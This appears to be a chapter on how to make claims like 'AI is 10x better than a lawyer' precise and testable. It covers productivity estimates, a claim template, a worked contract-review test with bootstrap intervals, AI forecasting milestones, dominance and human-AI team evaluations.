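The same reasoning applies to national productivity. In 2025 Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 of its own conversations with users and estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it had taken the user with AI. By its estimates, the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours on average without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80 percent, a fivefold speedup. The savings ranged from 20 percent for checking diagnostic images to 95 percent for compiling information from reports. In the most extreme example, people took 11 minutes to develop a curriculum that Claude estimated would need 4.5 hours, a multiplier of about 25.

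To get from tasks to the economy, Tamkin and McCrory matched the conversations to a US government catalogue of what each occupation does. They weighted every task by the share of working time it takes, as estimated by Claude, and by the occupation's share of all wages. Tasks that didn't appear in the conversations counted as no faster. Then they applied a rule called Hulten's theorem,

overall gain ≈ Σ w × ln(time without AI / time with AI)

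where w is a task's weight and the gain is on a logarithmic scale. By METR's account, people regularly use Claude for tasks with a combined weight of about 11 percent, so the gain is roughly 0.11 × ln 5, or 0.18. If everyone adopts the technology over ten years, US labour productivity grows by an extra 1.8 percent a year. That would double its average growth since 2019, but the total after ten years would still be only a factor of about 1.2.

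Hulten's theorem is exact for very small speedups. Using the logarithm for a fivefold speedup assumes that people keep spending the same share of their time on a task however quick it becomes, as in the Cobb-Douglas model. If they instead did the old tasks in the old proportions, Amdahl's law would give an overall speedup of 1 / (0.89 + 0.11/5), or 1.10, and the extra growth would be about 0.9 percent a year.

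Several biases make the estimate too high. It leaves out the time people spent checking or correcting Claude's work after the conversation, and people probably bring Claude the tasks on which it helps most. Controlled experiments have typically found smaller savings, ranging from 56 percent to a net loss of time. Tamkin and McCrory also tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with times recorded by developers. Claude's estimates ranked the tasks by length nearly as well as the developers' own estimates did, but they tended to be too high, especially for short tasks.

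METR objects more fundamentally that the catalogue's entries are broad groups of tasks, and people may use Claude only for the parts it speeds up most. With Claude, an assistant may write a memo five times as fast when all the source material is ready to paste in, but the same entry also covers invoices, letters and memos for which somebody first has to find the facts. Applying the fivefold speedup to the whole entry overstates the gain, possibly by a lot. METR therefore thinks the result is probably too high, even though an estimate weighted by old tasks would normally be a lower limit.

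Other biases make the estimate too low. The sample excludes uses of AI outside Claude's chatbot, and the estimate doesn't count the time needed to find a professional and explain the job. The calculation also leaves out scientific discoveries and any reorganisation of companies, although the largest gains from electricity and computers came from reorganising production rather than from doing the old tasks faster. Above all, it assumes that AI will stay at its 2025 level for ten years. The estimate was probably too high for the models Tamkin and McCrory studied, but it may well be too low as a forecast.

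## How should such a claim be written so that it can be tested?

A multiplier is easier to check if the claim has a fixed form, because anything missing then shows up as a blank. This form covers most cases:

> [System and version] does [tasks, with their source and weights] [number] times as [metric] as [baseline population]. The system had [conditions] and the people had [conditions]. The number is the [type of average] over [how many] tasks and [how many] people, with a 95 percent interval from [low] to [high].

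For a claim about uplift, the form compares people who use the system with similar people without it. It is much shorter than Wei and colleagues' checklist for human baselines and leaves out details such as recruitment, but it fits in a press release.

### "10x better than a lawyer"

Suppose a company advertises that "our AI is 10x better than a lawyer at contracts". The company can make this claim testable by specifying the tasks, metrics, conditions and human baseline, one at a time.

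| What the company settles | The claim so far |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Our AI is 10x better than a lawyer at contracts. |
| Metric | Our AI is ten times as fast as a lawyer at contracts and misses no more serious problems. |
| Tasks | Our AI reviews supplier contracts ten times as fast as a lawyer and misses no more serious problems. |
| Baseline population | Our AI reviews supplier contracts ten times as fast as company lawyers with three to ten years' experience and misses no more serious problems. |
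| Conditions | The same, when both sides get one attempt and the client's list of acceptable terms, and the lawyers have their usual templates and databases but no AI. |
| System | The same, for version 3.1 at its default settings. |

The company chose speed because time has a true zero. Speed alone would be a poor metric, since a program could get the best score by approving every contract without reading it. The condition about serious problems rules out such a program, but "serious problem" also needs a definition, such as a term that a senior lawyer would advise the client not to accept.

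The new claim replaces "contracts" with "reviews supplier contracts" because the company has no evidence about drafting or negotiating. A customer who mainly needs a negotiator will learn little from it, but can at least see that it doesn't cover negotiation. The number in the claim still has to be tested.

### Running the test

The company shouldn't pick the contracts itself. It could ask a dozen client firms to list every supplier contract they received last year, and draw from those lists at random. If long contracts are rare but take up much of the lawyers' time, it can draw separately from the short and long ones, then weight each group's results by its real share. The contracts should be unpublished, so that the AI can't have seen them in training, and no lawyer should get one they have worked on before.

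The AI and the lawyers then review the same contracts, so that the multiplier doesn't depend on who happened to get the harder ones. Each lawyer works through them in a different random order, because people speed up with practice and slow down when they're tired. The AI should review each contract several times, since its answers and running times vary.

The graders shouldn't know who wrote which review. Deleting the names isn't enough if the AI has a recognisable style, so someone should put all the reviews into the same template. At the end, the graders can guess whether a human or the AI wrote each one. If they are right 90 percent of the time, their opinion of AI may have affected the marks. The graders also need a way to give credit for real problems that aren't in the answer key.

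It may be hard to find lawyers who will work without AI, as METR found with software developers.

Before the first review, the company should publish its analysis plan, including the metric, the type of average and how it will count reviews that a lawyer gives up on. Without a plan, it could try several analyses and report the one most favourable to the AI. If 20 independent analyses each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly favouring the AI, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

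Honest researchers can also get different results depending on which analysis they choose. METR's main estimate of the speedup in Anthropic's progress was 1.9, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's alternative analyses ranged more widely, from 1.1 to 2.9, and a company with something to sell could have reported only the 2.9.

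### Six contracts and four lawyers

Here are invented results from a very small version of the test, in minutes. They are unrealistically regular, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Contract | Lawyer A | Lawyer B | Lawyer C | Lawyer D | AI | Typical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Cleaning | 20 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 2 | 20 |
| Consulting | 25 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 5 | 10 |
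| Equipment | 30 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 6 | 10 |
| Software licence | 50 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 20 | 5 |
| Outsourcing | 75 | 150 | 150 | 300 | 60 | 2.5 |

The typical ratio is the geometric mean of the four lawyers' times divided by the AI's time. The geometric mean of all six ratios is exactly 10, so the company seems to have been right.

But the contracts and the lawyers are both samples. Another six contracts or another four lawyers would have given a different number, and the interval should reflect both. The calculation is easier with logarithms. If h is a lawyer's time on a contract and a is the AI's, let

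r = ln(h / a)

and take the ordinary average of r over all 24 pairs of lawyer and contract. The multiplier is e raised to that average, which is the same geometric mean of 10. On this scale, errors become factors. An interval might run from 10 divided by 2 to 10 times 2, whereas 10 plus or minus 12 would include impossible negative values.

One way to get the interval is the bootstrap, which treats the sample as a stand-in for the population:

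1. Draw six contracts at random from the six, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw four lawyers in the same way.
3. Calculate the multiplier for this combination.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, then discard the lowest and highest 2.5 percent of the results.

The interval depends on what one resamples.

| What is resampled | 95 percent interval |
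|---|---|
| The 24 pairs, as if they were unrelated | 6.7 to 15 |
| Lawyers only | 5.9 to 17 |
| Contracts only | 5 to 20 |
| Contracts and lawyers | 4.2 to 24 |

The first row is a common mistake. Lawyer D is slow on every contract, so D's six times are not six independent pieces of evidence about how fast lawyers are. The third row shows that testing hundreds more lawyers would help only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few contracts.

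Even the interval in the last row is too narrow, because the bootstrap underestimates how much the population varies when samples are this small. A formula based on Student's t-distribution corrects for this and gives an interval of about 3.2 to 31.

These intervals describe the average ratio and don't predict the ratio for the next contract. Ratios for single contracts ranged from 2.5 to 40, so the company should report that range too. It should also report total time. The lawyers took 472.5 minutes on average for all six contracts and the AI took 93.5, so the AI was only about five times as fast overall. A client with this mix of work should plan for about a fivefold speedup, because the AI's advantage is smallest on the contracts that take longest.

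If the graders also found that the AI missed no more serious problems, the company could write:

> Version 3.1 of our AI, at its default settings, reviewed supplier contracts 10 times as fast as company lawyers with three to ten years' experience, without missing a larger number of serious problems. Both sides had one attempt and the client's list of acceptable terms, and the lawyers had their usual templates and databases but no AI. The figure of 10 is the geometric mean of the speed ratios across six randomly chosen contracts and four lawyers, with a 95 percent interval from 3.2 to 31. Ratios for single contracts ranged from 2.5 to 40, and the AI was 5 times as fast when total times were compared.

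This version is a worse advertisement than the original, but a competitor could repeat the test, and a buyer can see that it used too few contracts.

### Thirty times as fast, in thirty times as many copies

AI forecasters have tried to be this precise about systems that don't exist yet. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, depends on a milestone called the superhuman coder. Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, defined it as an AI system that meets these conditions:

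- With 5 percent of its computing budget, an AI company could run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has human research engineers.
- On average, each copy completes the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.
- The tasks include work in any of the company's researchers' specialities, but not deciding which experiments to do.

The definition supplies most of the necessary details, including that "30 times as fast" refers to the time a task takes, not how quickly the AI writes or thinks. Without the limit on computing, a system might qualify even if it were so expensive that the company could run only one copy. The two factors of 30, for speed and number of copies, multiply. A company with 100 engineers would have 3,000 copies, which together would do as much coding as 90,000 people as fast as its best engineer. The same system could therefore be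 called 30 times as productive if one copy is compared with one such person, or 900 times if all the copies are compared with a team of 100 such people.

The definition is still ambiguous. "The company's best engineer" may mean one person or the best person for each task. On a project they didn't know, METR's contractors took about ten times as long as its maintainers, so an AI that is 30 times as fast as a brilliant newcomer might be only three times as fast as the specialist. "On average" is also unclear. Lifland and colleagues read METR's data as showing that AI systems in early 2025 were about 30 times cheaper than humans on the median task but perhaps only 5 to 10 times cheaper when averaged across tasks.

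The forecasters shared a definition of a superhuman coder but disagreed about what would satisfy it. Lifland's median estimate was that it would need a time horizon of 10 years on METR's tasks, while Jurkovic's was 1.5 months, an 80-fold difference. The 10-year figure is for METR's usual tasks and human timings. For real work, timed with the best people under strong incentives, the requirement in the forecast is six months.

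In December 2025 the forecasters adopted an easier milestone, the automated coder. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) describes an AI that could replace all of a company's human coders, using 5 percent of the company's computing, without making the company slower than it would be with human coders and no AI, so the required multiplier is only 1. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains the milestone as the point at which the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An outsider could understand that choice without knowing about task weights, but a company is unlikely to make it just to settle a forecast.

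### What did "3X" mean to the forecasters?

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to define a multiplier for AI progress. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes their pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. One question was how likely a "3X acceleration" was before 2029. This term meant a two-year period in which effective compute grew by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

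Effective compute measures the combined gain from more computing power and better methods. It is how many times an older model's computing power developers would have needed to match a newer model, using the methods available when they built the older one and about three months to adapt them. If the newer model used twice the computing power, and its methods needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold.

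The "3" therefore multiplies an exponent. If effective compute grew by a factor of G each year from 2018 to 2024, it grew by G⁶ in total. Achieving the same growth in two years requires a factor of G³ per year. If G is 10, a "3X acceleration" would mean growth of 1,000 times a year, while someone who took "3X" to mean three times the usual yearly factor would expect 30.

METR's summary also uses two different baselines. It introduces the idea as three years of progress, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5 (2022 to 2025), happening every year, but the formal question uses 2018 to 2024. If progress was faster in the later period, the informal version is harder to satisfy.

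The definition also requires judging when two models perform equally well. METR rejected perplexity because it misses improvements made after pretraining, a reason Kaplan later gave too. The question refers instead to a hypothetical panel of experts who would compare the models' economic value. Nobody has to convene this panel, so the forecast might never get a definite answer.

Despite this care, METR saw signs in the written explanations that some participants had understood the concepts differently. The experts generally assumed that a 3X acceleration implied artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split. The median probability was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters. This gap is hard to interpret because there were so few participants and some may have been answering different questions. It might have helped to give everyone a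 few invented histories of AI progress and ask which ones counted as 3X.

The baseline matters outside surveys too. Anthropic's safety threshold, as Cotra summarises it, is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. METR's estimate of 1.9 uses a baseline from a period when Anthropic's researchers already had AI, and its interval includes values above and below 2, so we can't tell from the estimate alone whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

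### When nobody needs the details

People often use "10x" to mean an order of magnitude, closer to 10 than to 1 or 100. On a logarithmic scale, that covers everything from about 3.2 to 32, almost exactly the interval from the contract test. That range may be precise enough for deciding whether to try the AI, but not for deciding how many lawyers to keep, because the work of 100 lawyers would take 10 people at a true 10x and 31 at 3.2x.

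A better defence is that details are unnecessary when one side always wins. Nobody asks for a task distribution before agreeing that a calculator is better than a person at long division. The condition behind this intuition is called dominance. Let aᵢⱼ be the machine's score on task i by metric j and hᵢⱼ the human's, with higher scores better. The machine dominates if

aᵢⱼ ≥ hᵢⱼ for every task i and every reasonable metric j, and aᵢⱼ > hᵢⱼ for at least one

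If the AI outperforms everyone in the baseline population on every metric, under all the conditions the claim covers, then no weighting of the metrics can put the humans ahead. In that case, a speaker can say only "better" without leaving out anything important.

Dominance doesn't support "ten times", though. For one metric with positive scores, the multiplier is

Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢhᵢ = Σ vᵢ (aᵢ / hᵢ), where vᵢ = wᵢhᵢ / Σ wₖhₖ

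The new weights v also add up to one, so the multiplier is a weighted average of the ratios for the individual tasks and can fall anywhere between the smallest and the largest. In the contract test, the AI was faster than every lawyer on every contract, so it dominates on speed. The ratios ranged from 1.25 against Lawyer A on the outsourcing contract to 80 against Lawyer D on the confidentiality agreement, so the same results can support any multiplier in that range, depending on the choice of contracts and lawyer. A claim of "ten times, whatever the weights" would require a ratio of at least 10 in every case.

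Few claims about paid work meet even the weaker condition. An AI that is faster and cheaper than a human but misses more problems doesn't dominate, because a client might care most about catching the problems. Dominance on the tested tasks also doesn't guarantee dominance in other situations, as the Go program KataGo showed when it lost games to a strange trick.

Forecasters often use a weaker version with exceptions. The AI Futures Project defines "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI" as at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A commenter on the project's site objected that "virtually" was undefined. In the project's model, however, such an AI could fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The other 5 percent could include the job a reader cares about, so the weights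 matter here too.

### Should people and AI take the test together?

Some researchers think comparing an AI with a human is the wrong test. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue for more "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. They expect such tests to be more realistic, to measure qualities such as helpfulness directly, and to encourage companies to build AI that assists people instead of replacing them.

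Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a web page about the project, expresses a team's performance as

Y = f(K, L)

where K is the amount of computing, L is the minutes of human time and f depends on the AI model. Then f(0, L) is the person alone, f(K, 0) is the AI alone, and f(K, L) is the two together. One can also ask how much Y rises with one more minute of human time. If it doesn't rise at all, the person is no longer contributing to the result.

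The multiplier can vary with the quality required. Suppose a lawyer finds 90 percent of the serious problems in a contract in 60 minutes alone or 12 minutes with AI, an uplift of 5. To find 97 percent, the lawyer needs 120 minutes alone or 80 with AI, an uplift of 1.5. A claim about a human-AI team therefore has to specify the required quality, as well as the people and the computing budget.

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that tests of AI working alone encourage AI that replaces people, because researchers improve what benchmarks measure. Such tests also rarely reward asking a good question or admitting uncertainty. The paper cites earlier research which found that the most accurate AI isn't always the best teammate, because people can struggle to predict when a complicated model will be wrong.

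The researchers propose starting with real software problems and four groups: people alone, AI alone, people working with AI in real time, and people who hand over work and check it later. They would measure speed and quality, and also test people's unaided skill before and after. This would show whether someone who works five times as fast with AI is also getting worse at the job, which an ordinary multiplier leaves out. *CentaurEval (2025)* already compares people alone, AI alone and the two together on programming problems.

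Testing human-AI teams is slow and expensive, and the results are noisy because a team's score depends on how skilled its human members are at using AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using simulated people for early tests, but admit that current simulations probably underrepresent fatigue, bias and the variety of real users.

A team score can't replace a standalone score when the AI will work alone. A robotaxi passenger needs to know how safely the car drives without help, and a hospital that plans to let an AI answer patients at night needs to know how well it does when no doctor is available to correct it. A high team score could come from a weak AI whose mistakes a good doctor keeps correcting, or from a strong AI despite a doctor who keeps making its answers worse. Whether companies should build AI that assists people is important, but it doesn't affect whether a claim about an AI working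 alone is true.

Kulveit and colleagues largely accept this. They would keep standalone tests as a cheap first check, use simulated partners while developers refine a product, and save tests with real people mainly for systems close to release. For the contract claim, adding a third group made up of lawyers who use the AI would add some cost but make the test much more useful, because most clients will probably give the AI to their lawyers, and the slogan's "10x" does not estimate how much faster those lawyers would become.
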